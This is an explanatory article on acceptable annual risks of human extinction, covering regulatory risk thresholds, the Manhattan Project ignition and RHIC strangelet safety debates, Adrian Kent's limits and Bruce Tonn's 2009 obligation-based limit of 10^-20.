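# Acceptable annual risk of human extinction in 2000s futures studies

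## What does it mean to set an acceptable risk of human extinction?

Human extinction is the death of every human being, leaving no descendants. An acceptable risk is a probability of harm that a society or its regulators will tolerate. Regulators have set such probabilities for decades, for example for drug residues in meat and for chemical plants near housing. The American futurist Bruce Tonn derived acceptable limits for extinction risk in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (2009), based on three obligations that people alive now owe to later generations. All the limits are at or below 10^-20, or one chance in a hundred billion billion.

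Bruce Tonn works in futures studies, the academic study of possible, probable and preferable futures, often through scenarios and long-range planning. Tonn was a professor of public policy at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, and now heads Three3, a scientific and educational nonprofit in Knoxville. *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction* (Tonn and Tonn, 2025) compares the ethics of futures studies with a doctor's. Doctors undertake to do no harm, while futurists urge living people to meet their obligations to future generations. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory near Knoxville, lists Tonn's *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction* among its publications. Tonn's book *Anticipation, Sustainability, Futures and Human Extinction* (2021) has a chapter on twelve "perpetual obligations".

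The 2009 paper on acceptable risk appeared in September, in issue 7 of that year's volume of *Futures*, a journal of policy, planning and futures studies. Readers easily mistake it for part of the special issue on human extinction, issue 10 of the same volume, which Tonn and MacGregor (2009) introduced in *Are we doomed?*.

### Where regulators get their numbers

Until about 1960 toxicologists assumed that a chemical does harm only above some threshold dose. They set limits by finding a dose with no visible effect and dividing it by a safety factor, commonly 100. By the 1970s many scientists thought that a mutation in a single cell could start a cancer, so even a tiny dose of a carcinogen would carry some risk. A regulator who did not want to ban a useful substance then had to decide how small a chance of cancer would count as safe. Extinction poses the same difficulty, because no policy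 can reduce its probability to zero.

The best-known figure for an acceptable risk is one in a million. *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) traces it to a food scare. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, officials found traces of a cancer-causing herbicide in cranberries, and the government asked the National Cancer Institute how to tell which doses were safe. Two of the institute's scientists, Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan, calculated how many laboratory animals a safety test would need. The calculation required a definition of "safe", so for the purposes of discussion they chose a 1 in 100 million chance of developing cancer. Mantel later said of the figure, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

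The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) borrowed that figure in 1973, when it proposed rules for residues of cancer-causing drugs in meat. Its final rule of 1977 allowed a risk a hundred times higher, 1 in a million over a lifetime. The agency called the stricter figure "unduly limiting" and said it did little more to protect health, according to rulemaking notices quoted in *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*. It wanted the highest limit that would not significantly raise the risk of cancer, so that farmers could keep using the drugs. It admitted that choosing between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 had been hard. *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (Rodricks, 2019), a memoir by a former FDA scientist, credits the 1973 proposal to the agency's chief lawyer, Peter Barton Hutt.

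So the number was a power of ten chosen as a compromise between health and commerce. Kelly also claims that there was almost no public debate about it, with only two comments on the proposed rules. That is probably an exaggeration, since the FDA wrote in 1979 that many comments had called 1 in 100 million too conservative, though the two counts may refer to different rounds of consultation. In its regulations, FDA (2018) still equates "no significant increase" in human cancer risk with a maximum lifetime risk of 1 in a million in the test animals.

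Kelly's more important complaint is that other agencies changed what the number meant. The FDA meant it as a risk so low that a regulator need not look further, but other agencies came to treat it as the highest risk anyone may be exposed to. Kelly likens this to posting the slowest speed a speedometer can register as the speed limit on a motorway. In practice, regulators allowed higher risks. The Environmental Protection Agency's 1990 rules for hazardous waste sites called 1 in a million a "point of departure" and accepted risks up to 1 in 10,000. Kelly also cites a survey of 132 federal decisions, which found that regulators were in effect tolerating about 1 in 10,000. Kelly was arguing that clean-ups cost too much, but the distinction between a risk too small to bother with and a risk too large to permit does not depend on that argument.

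British regulators set explicit limits for both acceptable and unacceptable risk. After the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish the levels of risk it thought tolerable, so that the public and Parliament could respond. HSE's fullest statement is its 2001 document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which industry uses widely, according to the safety consultants Burnup and Smith. HSE considers an individual's risk of death "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million a year. For members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society, it considers a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable. A risk between these limits is tolerable if whoever creates it has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

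A figure for acceptable risk means little without its unit of time. The British "one in a million" is a risk of death per year, while the American one is a risk of cancer per lifetime. Over seventy years, the British figure adds up to about 1 in 14,000, roughly seventy times the American one.

Like Tonn, HSE sets a ceiling on risk. If a regulator only weighed the cost of each precaution against the harm it prevents, HSE argues, a large enough benefit could justify any risk. The ceiling reflects the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. In principle, HSE will refuse any activity above the ceiling, whatever its benefits, except in exceptional circumstances. HSE concedes that officials who enforce a ceiling tend to reason from unrealistic worst cases and spend too much on them. It also says society may refuse hazards whose consequences are "too extreme, however small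 the likelihood".

### How safe is safe enough?

In the 1970s, researchers looked for a less arbitrary way to set acceptable levels of risk, asking "How safe is safe enough?" Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, proposed inferring the answer from economic data. He believed that society has arrived by trial and error at a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity, so the risks people already run for a given benefit show what they accept.

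A group of psychologists tested another method, which was to ask people directly. They had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought current risks were too high, and the risks they perceived bore little systematic relation to the benefits. However, the levels of risk they said they would accept did rise with the benefits. This is a problem for Starr because it suggests that people would not choose the risks they live with.

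Neither trial and error nor surveys can set an acceptable risk of extinction. Trial and error works only if someone survives to learn from the error. Surveys reach only people who are alive, and most of those with something to lose may not have been born. Tonn instead looked for a limit by asking what obligations living people have.

### One person and everybody

Most regulatory limits cap the risk to each individual. Suppose each of the world's eight billion people has a one-in-a-million chance of dying this year from some technology. If the deaths are separate accidents, about 8,000 people die each year and humanity survives. If the technology instead kills either nobody or everybody, the expected number of deaths is still 8,000 a year, but there is a one-in-a-million chance each year of human extinction. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, so a limit on individual risk would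 allow both technologies or forbid both.

Regulators face a smaller version of this problem. For a single major industrial site, HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE did not derive that figure from a principle either, but took it from the cluster of oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements and discussion in Parliament.

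Extending HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths to human extinction gives a result that depends almost entirely on how quickly the permitted frequency falls as deaths rise, and nobody has any experience of that at such a scale. If it falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for eight billion deaths is about 10^-12 a year. If it falls with the square of the number of deaths, to express a special aversion to large disasters, the limit is about 8 × 10^-21, eight orders of magnitude lower. The second figure is slightly below Tonn's 10^-20, but the agreement is a coincidence. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not work even for burst dams and crowds in stadiums.

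Extending the line also leaves out the loss of future generations. Humanity might recover from a catastrophe that killed eight billion people and left a few thousand survivors, but extinction would also prevent everyone who would have lived later from existing. HSE mentions the fear of harming future generations irreversibly, but only as one of several concerns with no agreed weighting.

### From a yearly risk to a cumulative one

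The annual risk of extinction is the probability that it happens in a given year, provided it has not happened before. If that probability is p, humanity gets through one year with probability 1 - p. If p stays the same, it gets through n years with probability (1 - p)^n, and so the chance of extinction at some point within n years is

1 - (1 - p)^n

The Stern Review, the study of the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, supplies a familiar example. Economists usually give future welfare less weight than present welfare. Stern thought it wrong to do so merely because the future comes later, but allowed one reason for a small discount, namely that future people may never exist. The Review put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year for this purpose. Over a century the formula gives 1 - 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. (Multiplying 0.1% by 100 gives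 10%, slightly too much, because humanity can die out only once.)

An annual risk that sounds negligible can therefore be alarming over a longer period. The table applies the formula to Stern's assumption, HSE's two thresholds for individual risk, and 10^-20. It uses the HSE thresholds only as example values.

| Annual risk | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years | Over 1 million years |
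|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (Stern) | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | practically 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 10^-20 | 10^-16 % | 10^-15 % | 10^-14 % | 10^-12 % |

On Stern's assumption, humanity has less than 1 chance in 20,000 of surviving another 10,000 years, about as long as agriculture has existed. This is not a forecast, because the formula holds p constant only to keep Stern's sums finite. If we think the true annual risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, averaging the two rates and applying the formula gives about a 0.7% chance of surviving 10,000 years. The correct method is to calculate the chance of survival under each rate and then average the results, which gives about 49.5%. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that the risk is low, which averaging the rates obscures.

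The reverse conversion, from total risk to annual risk, matters more for setting limits. For small risks, the annual limit is roughly the total risk one would accept divided by the number of years. A society willing to accept a 1% chance of extinction over the next century can allow 1 in 10,000 a year. If it wants the same 1% to cover a million years, it can allow only 1 in 100 million a year. Much of the disagreement over how strict a limit should be is therefore about how far ahead to look. But a long time horizon alone would hardly produce a limit as strict as Tonn's 10^-20 a year. At that rate, the total risk would take about 10^18 years to reach 1%, some 70 million times the present age of the universe.

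### Size, badness and permission

Discussions of extinction often run together three questions that call for different kinds of answer.

The size of the risk is a question of fact, even if the evidence is poor. The Stern Review's figure of 0.1% a year is a rough assumption about that size, and nothing in how the Review uses it implies that such a risk would be acceptable.

How bad extinction would be is a question of value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats extinction as one kind of existential risk, a wider category that also includes the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), he argues that on many theories of value, even a small reduction in such risk is enormously valuable.

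Tonn's paper addresses how much risk of extinction a society may accept. Knowing how likely extinction is and how bad it would be does not settle this question. Two people might agree that the risk is one in a million a year and that extinction would be the worst thing that could happen, yet disagree about whether to set a limit. One might want to keep reducing the risk as long as each further reduction is worth the resources it takes, and have no use for a limit. The other might think that the living have no right to impose more than a certain risk on their successors, whatever they gain by it.

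Stern's figure is an estimate of the risk of human extinction, while Tonn's is a limit on how much risk is acceptable. The two are therefore consistent, even though Stern's is 10^17 times larger. Anyone who accepts both must conclude that humanity is running a far greater risk than is acceptable.

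## What limits on extinction risk were proposed before 2009?

The people who put a number on an acceptable risk of extinction before Tonn were physicists, and each number arose from a particular bomb or experiment that somebody wanted to go ahead with.

### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported the recollections of Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. During the Second World War Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, had taken a train to Michigan to warn Compton that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse the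 hydrogen in seawater or the nitrogen in the air. Fusion releases energy, so the reaction might sustain itself until it had consumed the oceans or the atmosphere. Calculation put the chance at "slightly less" than Compton's limit, and the work continued.

It is hard to see what calculation this could have been. In 1946 three of the project's physicists, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, wrote up why the air would not ignite. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that would escape as radiation, and found that the losses always exceeded the gains. They acknowledged a "distant probability" that the burning might spread in some more complicated way, and asked for further work. But the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that no probability of disaster can be derived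 from their analysis, which calculated only a ratio of energies.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, rejected the figure. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in the 1970s, after another physicist had revived Buck's story. When Kent asked him about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large".

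Compton may never have given the three-in-a-million figure. Philip Ball reports in Nautilus that Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Ball also wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent concludes that Compton did give the figure, because a man wrongly accused of gambling with the future of humanity would surely have corrected the record, and as far as Kent knows, Compton never did. If Kent is right, Compton thought the bomb justified a real risk of at most about three in a million.

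Even so, this was one man's limit for a single event in one wartime project, not an annual limit. It has also been misquoted. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million instead of three in a million, which makes it nine times stricter. Writers on AI safety have nevertheless taken up the limit.

### The collider at Brookhaven

The next dispute concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. In July 1999, shortly before it was due to start, *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter asking whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned another possibility, a "strangelet". Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case* that Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but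 questions about the collider's safety spread through the media anyway. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report. They had finished by the end of September, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks. Theorists have speculated that matter that also contains many strange quarks might be more stable, and a strangelet is a small lump of it. A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons and sit harmlessly in whatever material it landed in. A negatively charged one would attract and absorb a nucleus, grow, and perhaps go on to absorb the whole planet, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius with roughly the mass of the Earth.

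For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, even in very small lumps. The collisions would have to produce such a lump, and it would have to carry a negative charge. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the director's panel (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) thought each condition unlikely and considered the theoretical case against a disaster sufficient by itself. However, the panel preferred not to rely on theory alone, so it also looked for natural versions of the experiment.

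Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for about five billion years without destroying it. The panel calculated that iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron nuclei in the lunar surface some 10^28 times, while ten years of RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10^11 collisions. But the comparison is not exact. RHIC collides two beams head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive, whereas one produced on the Moon would be moving fast and would probably break up against other nuclei. RHIC also collides gold, which is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays. The Moon's survival gives strong, weak or no reassurance, depending on how closely one insists on reproducing the conditions at RHIC.

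Three physicists with posts at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, based a limit on collisions between cosmic rays in space (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz 1999, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*). A few of these collisions are nearly head-on and would leave slow strangelets behind. The strangelets would drift into the gas from which stars form, and each contaminated star would eventually turn into strange matter in an explosion resembling a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and from that rate the three calculated that the chance of a dangerous strangelet is below 10^-19 per collision. At 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, the limit is 2 × 10^-9 a year, or 2 × 10^-8 over the collider's planned ten years.

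Each of these figures is an upper bound, the highest risk consistent with the evidence, and the true risk may be zero. Problems began at Brookhaven when physicists treated these bounds as proof that the risk was acceptable.

### Safe for 500 million years

Dar and colleagues concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". That is how long the collider would be expected to take to make one dangerous strangelet at the highest risk their evidence allowed, 2 × 10^-9 a year. But at that rate, the chance of destroying the Earth within 500 million years is about 63%. In a more pessimistic case, in which strangelets consume stars slowly and so less visibly, the bound was a hundred times weaker, and by the same reasoning they called five million years of running safe.

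The panel, Busza and colleagues, made the same mistake when they treated as safe the level at which RHIC would be expected to produce one dangerous strangelet during its life. They wrote that the supernova bound was a hundred million times lower than this level. They also wrote that two of their less favourable lunar calculations still left "a comfortable margin of error". In the weaker of the two, if RHIC were going to make one dangerous strangelet, the Moon should already have been exposed to about 10,000 of them. That factor of 10,000 rules out only a risk well above 1 in 10,000.

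In a note added in 2015, Kent guesses at how four distinguished physicists overlooked this. If disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon's chance of having survived would be about e^-10,000, which is effectively zero, and they may have assumed that such a tiny number ruled out small risks as well. It doesn't, because the risk enters in the exponent. If the chance of disaster at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would fall from 10,000 to one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

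After Kent wrote to them, Busza and colleagues revised their paper. They improved the lunar bounds about tenfold, dropped the reassuring descriptions and said they were not trying to decide what risk would be acceptable. They also conceded a loophole in the supernova argument, for which they thanked Kent and another correspondent. A strangelet that lived for a fraction of a second would have time to stop in solid matter near the collider and begin to grow, but one made in deep space would decay long before any star formed around it. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, lists several such loopholes and says none of them weakens the theoretical arguments, which Busza and colleagues still considered compelling.

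The retraction changed the public case for RHIC from "nature has already done this experiment" to "our theory rules it out", but it was not an admission that the machine was dangerous. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the original report, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the unrevised version.

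Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin was about 50,000 times smaller for ALICE, CERN's own planned heavy-ion experiment, because its collisions would be more energetic and fewer such collisions occur naturally. Over ten years, that works out to a bound of roughly 1 in 1,000. They suggested improving this bound.

### Kent's arithmetic

None of the physicists had said what risk would be acceptable. Kent tried to work that out from judgments people already make about ordinary dangers, in a paper he first circulated in 2000. He set aside the theoretical arguments and asked whether the bounds alone would be reassuring enough. To test this, he supposed that the risk was as high as the bound allowed and asked whether we would still go ahead.

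He begins with the people alive at the time, about 6 × 10^9. The expected number of deaths is the probability of disaster multiplied by the population. For the main supernova bound, this is

2 × 10^-8 × 6 × 10^9 = 120

The table does the same for the other bounds, using the panel's revised figures for the Moon.

| Evidence | Bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, counting iron nuclei at energies below RHIC's | 2 × 10^-11 | 0.12 |
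| Supernovae, if stars are destroyed quickly | 2 × 10^-8 | 120 |
| Supernovae, if stars are destroyed slowly | 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 |
| Moon, counting only very heavy nuclei such as gold | 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 |
| Moon, counting iron nuclei only at RHIC's energy | 10^-5 | 60,000 |

If one insists on both gold and RHIC's energy, the Moon gives no bound at all.

Álvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN physicists, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. A risk of 2 × 10^-8 sounds trivial, and Kent notes that it is comparable to a typical American's annual chance of being killed by a shark. He defends the multiplication with two principles of risk analysis: a gamble is at least as bad as its average outcome, because people are normally averse to risk, and losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. Together these imply that a 2 × 10^-8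 chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain.

Anyone who rejects the second principle must hold that each additional death matters less as the total rises, which is an awkward way to defend an experiment. If the multiplication is valid, it is hard to avoid concluding that the risk was politically unacceptable, because no government would have approved RHIC knowing that it would kill exactly 120 members of the public. Kent guesses that most people would tolerate fewer than about ten deaths. For the risk to be negligible, the expected number of deaths must be far below one, which means a probability far below 1.6 × 10^-10.

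Kent then looks for an official standard. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board had set rules in 1992 for the disposal of solid nuclear waste. The risk of serious harm to the people most exposed had to stay below 10^-5 a year, and operators had to keep reducing it until it fell below 10^-6. The Board also set a separate maximum of 10^-6 a year for unlikely natural events that could cause serious harm. Accidents of this kind would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent therefore takes the policy to be that nobody may impose a risk above 10^-6 a year of killing about five people. The whole population is about a billion times larger, so the equivalent risk of killing everyone is a billion times smaller:

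10^-6 ÷ 10^9 = 10^-15 a year

Kent says an acceptable risk should be well below this, because we may be right to be especially averse to large disasters. On the supernova evidence alone, RHIC's risk could have been two million times higher.

The weak point in Kent's calculation is the choice of starting rule. HSE's limit for major industrial sites, extended in the same proportional way, gave about 10^-12 a year, a thousand times more lenient than Kent's limit. If Kent had started from the Board's general ceiling of 10^-5, he would have got 10^-14. Choosing a different respectable regulation can thus move the limit by a factor of a thousand or more, but all of these limits are far below the 2 × 10^-9 a year that Dar and colleagues called safe.

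### Adding the unborn

So far Kent has counted only people who are alive. He thinks that later generations matter as much as his contemporaries, partly because he sees no good reason to prefer an unknown contemporary to an unknown successor. He supposes that humanity lasts as long as the Earth remains habitable, about 10^9 years, with a population of 10^10 and lives of 100 years, and that nobody settles other planets. The number of future lives is then

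10^10 × 10^9 ÷ 10^2 = 10^17

This is 10^7 times the present population in round numbers, so the limit falls by the same factor, from 10^-15 to 10^-22 a year.

Kent calls the calculation crude, and its result depends almost entirely on the assumption that humanity would otherwise survive for a billion years. If extinction instead had the 0.1% annual probability that the Stern Review assumed, humanity would last another thousand years on average. That period would contain about 10^11 lives, and Kent's method would give a looser limit of 10^-16. This is uncomfortable because the method allows more additional danger the more dangerous the world already is.

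Another problem is deciding who loses if future people never exist. Kent cites the Radiological Protection Board's rule that people living at any future time should be protected at least as well as people now. This supports giving equal weight to a person in the year 3000 who might drink contaminated water, but it does not obviously support counting a person who is never born because we went extinct. Kent admits that the question is difficult, and approaches it differently by asking whether it would be far worse if everyone died than if almost everyone did, supposing the planet remained fit for the survivors. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same, so anyone who answers yes must place a high value on future lives. Kent does not claim to know which answer most people would give.

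### Would such limits stop everything?

Four objections had come up in Kent's discussions with colleagues. The most obvious is that he counts the harms of an experiment and ignores its benefits. Kent replies that the comparison with 120 certain deaths already takes the benefits into account, because people would refuse to accept those deaths even knowing what the collider was for. He adds that benefits can show at most that a risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible, and Brookhaven had not argued that the risk was worth taking. He concedes that the objection has some force against the stricter figures, because RHIC might lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and the chance of that, though small, need not be small compared with 10^-15.

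Whether the benefits could justify Compton's limit of three in a million depends almost wholly on whether future lives count. The world then held about 2.3 billion people, so that risk meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The war was killing around 20,000 people a day, and many people would have accepted the risk if the alternative was that Hitler might get the bomb first. With Kent's 10^17 future lives included, the same risk means an expected loss of 300 billion lives, which no benefit to the people of 1945 could outweigh.

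Kent also responds to the objection that limits this strict are utopian and would halt progress. He answers that regulators already work with 10^-6, and that nobody has shown why the risk from a specific mechanism could not be many orders of magnitude lower. More theoretical work before RHIC started, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have tightened the bounds. He accepts that some experiments might have to wait or never happen. If the policy proved impossible to apply consistently, it would need rethinking, but he wants to see actual examples first.

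In their revised paper, Busza and colleagues calculated that the supernova evidence puts the risk from RHIC below about 10^-21 over the collider's life, or 10^-22 a year, which matches Kent's strictest figure. The calculation assumes that collisions between iron nuclei at lower energies produce strangelets as readily as collisions between gold nuclei at RHIC. The result is only as trustworthy as that assumption, and nobody could claim to be certain of it to anything like one part in 10^21.

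Some of the people Kent spoke to thought he gave too much importance to survival. They argued that individuals take risks for pleasure all the time, and that a species that worries about tiny dangers might live less well. Kent calls this arguable, but says that policy counts lives because people agree on their value more than on anything else.

The last objection included a rival limit, the "asteroid test", which people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed. Under this test, an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might or might not cause human extinction, so the limit would be about 10^-9 a year. The main supernova bound, at 2 × 10^-9, would narrowly have failed even this test. Kent doubts the principle. Everyone alive will die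 within about 120 years, but he argues that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify the deaths by saying they added little to the natural total. Humanity may also be able to deflect asteroids, in which case their risk is not a fixed standard for judging other risks. He concedes that many thoughtful people find the test persuasive.

Kent did not expect his own figures to settle the matter. He wanted society, including experts with no stake in the result, to agree on acceptable risks before anyone proposed a hazardous experiment. But he doubted that people would ever clearly agree to neglect catastrophe risks below, for instance, 10^-20, and no others. Six years later Tonn arrived at the same number. Kent had picked it only as an illustration and got his own limits by scaling up existing regulations, while Tonn started from obligations, so the match is no evidence that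 Tonn took the figure from Kent.

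## How did Bruce Tonn get from obligations to a limit of 10^-20?

Bruce Tonn wrote about duties to later generations for about twenty years before he expressed them as a probability. He began with environmental planning, and extinction became his main concern as he looked further ahead.

### Five hundred years, then a thousand

In *Philosophical Aspects of 500-Year Planning*, Tonn (1988), then in the Energy Division at Oak Ridge, described environmental problems that seriously threaten the world's societies, which he called 500-year problems. Planning for them involves large uncertainties over very long periods, and he thought the planning methods needed a philosophical foundation. In particular, he thought planners had to be able to determine whether present generations are meeting their obligations to future ones. This requires a standard that present generations could fail to meet, so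 it is more demanding than urging people to care about posterity.

In 1991 Tonn proposed amending the US Constitution to create a Court of Generations. *Philosophical, institutional, and decision making frameworks for meeting obligations to future generations* (Tonn, 2018) cites later work on institutions, including a 1996 design for future-oriented government, a 2001 article on institutions to look after nuclear and hazardous waste sites, and a 2005 article on the House of Lords as guardians of future generations. Waste sites are perhaps the clearest practical case for such institutions, since some of the material stays dangerous for longer than any government has lasted.

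Tonn's 1999 essay "Transcending oblivion" argued that life on Earth should aim to leave the solar system before the Sun dies, according to *Who We Are*, a page on Invitation to ETI, a website addressed to extraterrestrial intelligence. He saw no urgency about leaving, but he worried that present behaviour might make it impossible or delay it by many millions of years. He wanted new indicators to track both the progress and the risks.

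Tonn (2002), in *Distant futures and the environment*, connected this distant goal with environmental policy. He assumed that we ought to maintain life on Earth, that humans may be the only species intelligent enough to do it, and that a catastrophic die-off of other species would also wipe out humans. Together these premises make it imperative to prevent such a die-off, and he worked out what that would mean for the Southern Appalachian region of the United States. The argument depends heavily on the third premise, because without it humans might survive a die-off and still be able to protect the remaining life.

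Tonn next proposed a planning horizon of a thousand years in a 2004 article, and defended it again in *Futures sustainability* (2007). He argued that shorter horizons hide slow threats. Oil supplies might be manageable for ten years but exhausted within a thousand. A small yearly loss of rainforest looks tolerable until someone adds it up over a thousand years. He also thought a long horizon would discourage defeatism. Nobody can yet defend the Earth against collisions with objects from space, so a short-term planner may see little point in funding a defense, but the chance of developing the technology is much better over a thousand years.

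His plan had fourteen parts, including fresh water, nuclear waste, defence against threats from space and the preservation of scientific knowledge. He suggested using the probability of human extinction to decide how much effort the plan deserved. For example, if society considered a risk above one in 10 billion unacceptable at any time in the future, it would devote more resources to long-term survival whenever the risk exceeded that limit, and fewer when it did not.

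Tonn offered one in 10 billion only as an example and did not derive it. Two years later his limits were at least ten billion times stricter.

### Are humans the best hope for life from Earth?

*Futures sustainability* rests on three principles. The first and most important is to ensure that life from Earth survives into the distant future. The second is to ensure that Homo sapiens survives, and Tonn uses that term to include any species that evolves from us or that we engineer. The third is to protect the potential of life from Earth to outlast the Sun.

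Finding another habitable planet could take from several thousand to hundreds of thousands of years, depending on how fast probes travel and how far they must go. Settling it could take thousands more. Tonn therefore wanted "sustainability" to cover at least tens of thousands of years.

Humans matter in this scheme because they can plan. About 250 million years ago some 96% of species died out, and 65 million years ago an asteroid ended the age of the dinosaurs. No creature alive at the time could foresee either disaster or do anything about it, and Tonn writes that life came through only by chance. But humans are also destroying other species, and some people argue that the rest of life would be better off without them. He takes this seriously enough to test it with a thought experiment involving three probabilities:

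- p, the chance that humans avoid extinction and settle beyond the solar system
- q, the chance that new intelligent life evolves if humans die out
- r, the chance that this new species succeeds, if it evolves in time

Human extinction would be better for life from Earth only if

q × r > p

This can never hold if q is smaller than p, because r cannot exceed 1. It also cannot hold if the new species would be exactly as capable as humans (r = p), because q is less than 1. If humans have a 10% chance of success and there is a 20% chance that intelligence evolves again, the new species would need a better than 50% chance of success, more than five times ours. Tonn sees no reason to expect this, since a new species could as easily be worse than us as better. He also doubts that q is high, because evolution might have to start again from bacteria, with between several hundred million and a few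 billion years left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

Tonn's argument is stronger than he makes it look. Comparing p with q × r leaves out the possibility that humans survive for a while, fail, and are succeeded by another intelligent species. This in effect assumes that a human failure would ruin the planet for other species, which is what the people he is answering fear. Any chance of recovery after such a failure would strengthen the case for human survival.

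However, the experiment shows only that survival is preferable to extinction, not how small the risk must be. Its case for survival also rests mainly on humans' value as guardians. Tonn accepts that if humans cannot change their behaviour, it would be better for life on Earth if they died out sooner, leaving more time for a replacement. On this reasoning, the duty to survive depends on how well humans act as guardians, whereas a duty owed to future people does not.

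Tonn put survival above many other considerations, including popular consent. He denied that a government was legitimate merely because its people accepted it. A government that encouraged unrestrained use of fossil fuels, or spent too much on its armed forces and too little on public health, would violate his principles, and he thought life on Earth would benefit if somebody replaced it. He doubted that most people would think far enough ahead to demand this themselves. He and his colleagues had surveyed almost 600 people, mostly well educated, asking how many years "the future" means when someone says people should be more concerned about it. The median answer was ten years.

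The article ends with a list of questions for futurists, including how likely humans are to become extinct in the next several thousand years and whether that risk is acceptable.

### Three duties

Tonn took up the second half of that question in the 2009 paper on acceptable risk. He based his limits, all 10^-20 or lower, on three duties he called the criteria of Fairness, Unfinished Business and Maintaining Options. The paper's abstract gives these names and the result, but it does not define the criteria, give the numbers used in the calculations, or state the period 10^-20 covers. An annual limit is the natural reading. If the figure instead covered Tonn's usual thousand-year horizon, the annual limit would be 10^-23.

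What each duty requires is clearer from his other writings and from philosophers who have discussed the same ideas.

Fairness presumably forbids people alive now to expose later generations to dangers they would not accept for themselves. Nobody chooses when to be born, and people born later have no say in decisions made now. Britain's radiological protection rules, which Kent used, already applied a version of this principle to nuclear waste. In *Futures sustainability* Tonn attacked economic theories that discount moral obligations to people merely because they live in the future, so he probably meant to give distant generations full weight. Although Tonn wants to protect people a million years away, Tonn and Tonn start with much nearer generations. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society must concern itself with at least the next two generations, and recommend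 on that basis that futurists talk about children and grandchildren.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett expressed the idea of Unfinished Business in 1978, when he wrote that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon" because humanity has begun long-term endeavours that it has not completed. Knutzen (2023) quotes Bennett in *Unfinished Business* and includes Tonn's 2009 paper among the works that suggest the same idea. Bennett wanted humanity to continue even though he did not think that the happiness of possible people gives us any reason to create them.

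This matters for a limit on extinction risk because one of Kent's difficulties was deciding who loses if future people never exist. Someone who thinks that an unborn person loses nothing can still regret that humanity never finished what it started. But Bennett regarded his attitude as a personal preference, and a preference gives nobody the right to restrict what others do. Tonn's criterion makes it an obligation to finish what humanity started, a much stronger claim that needs an argument Bennett did not supply.

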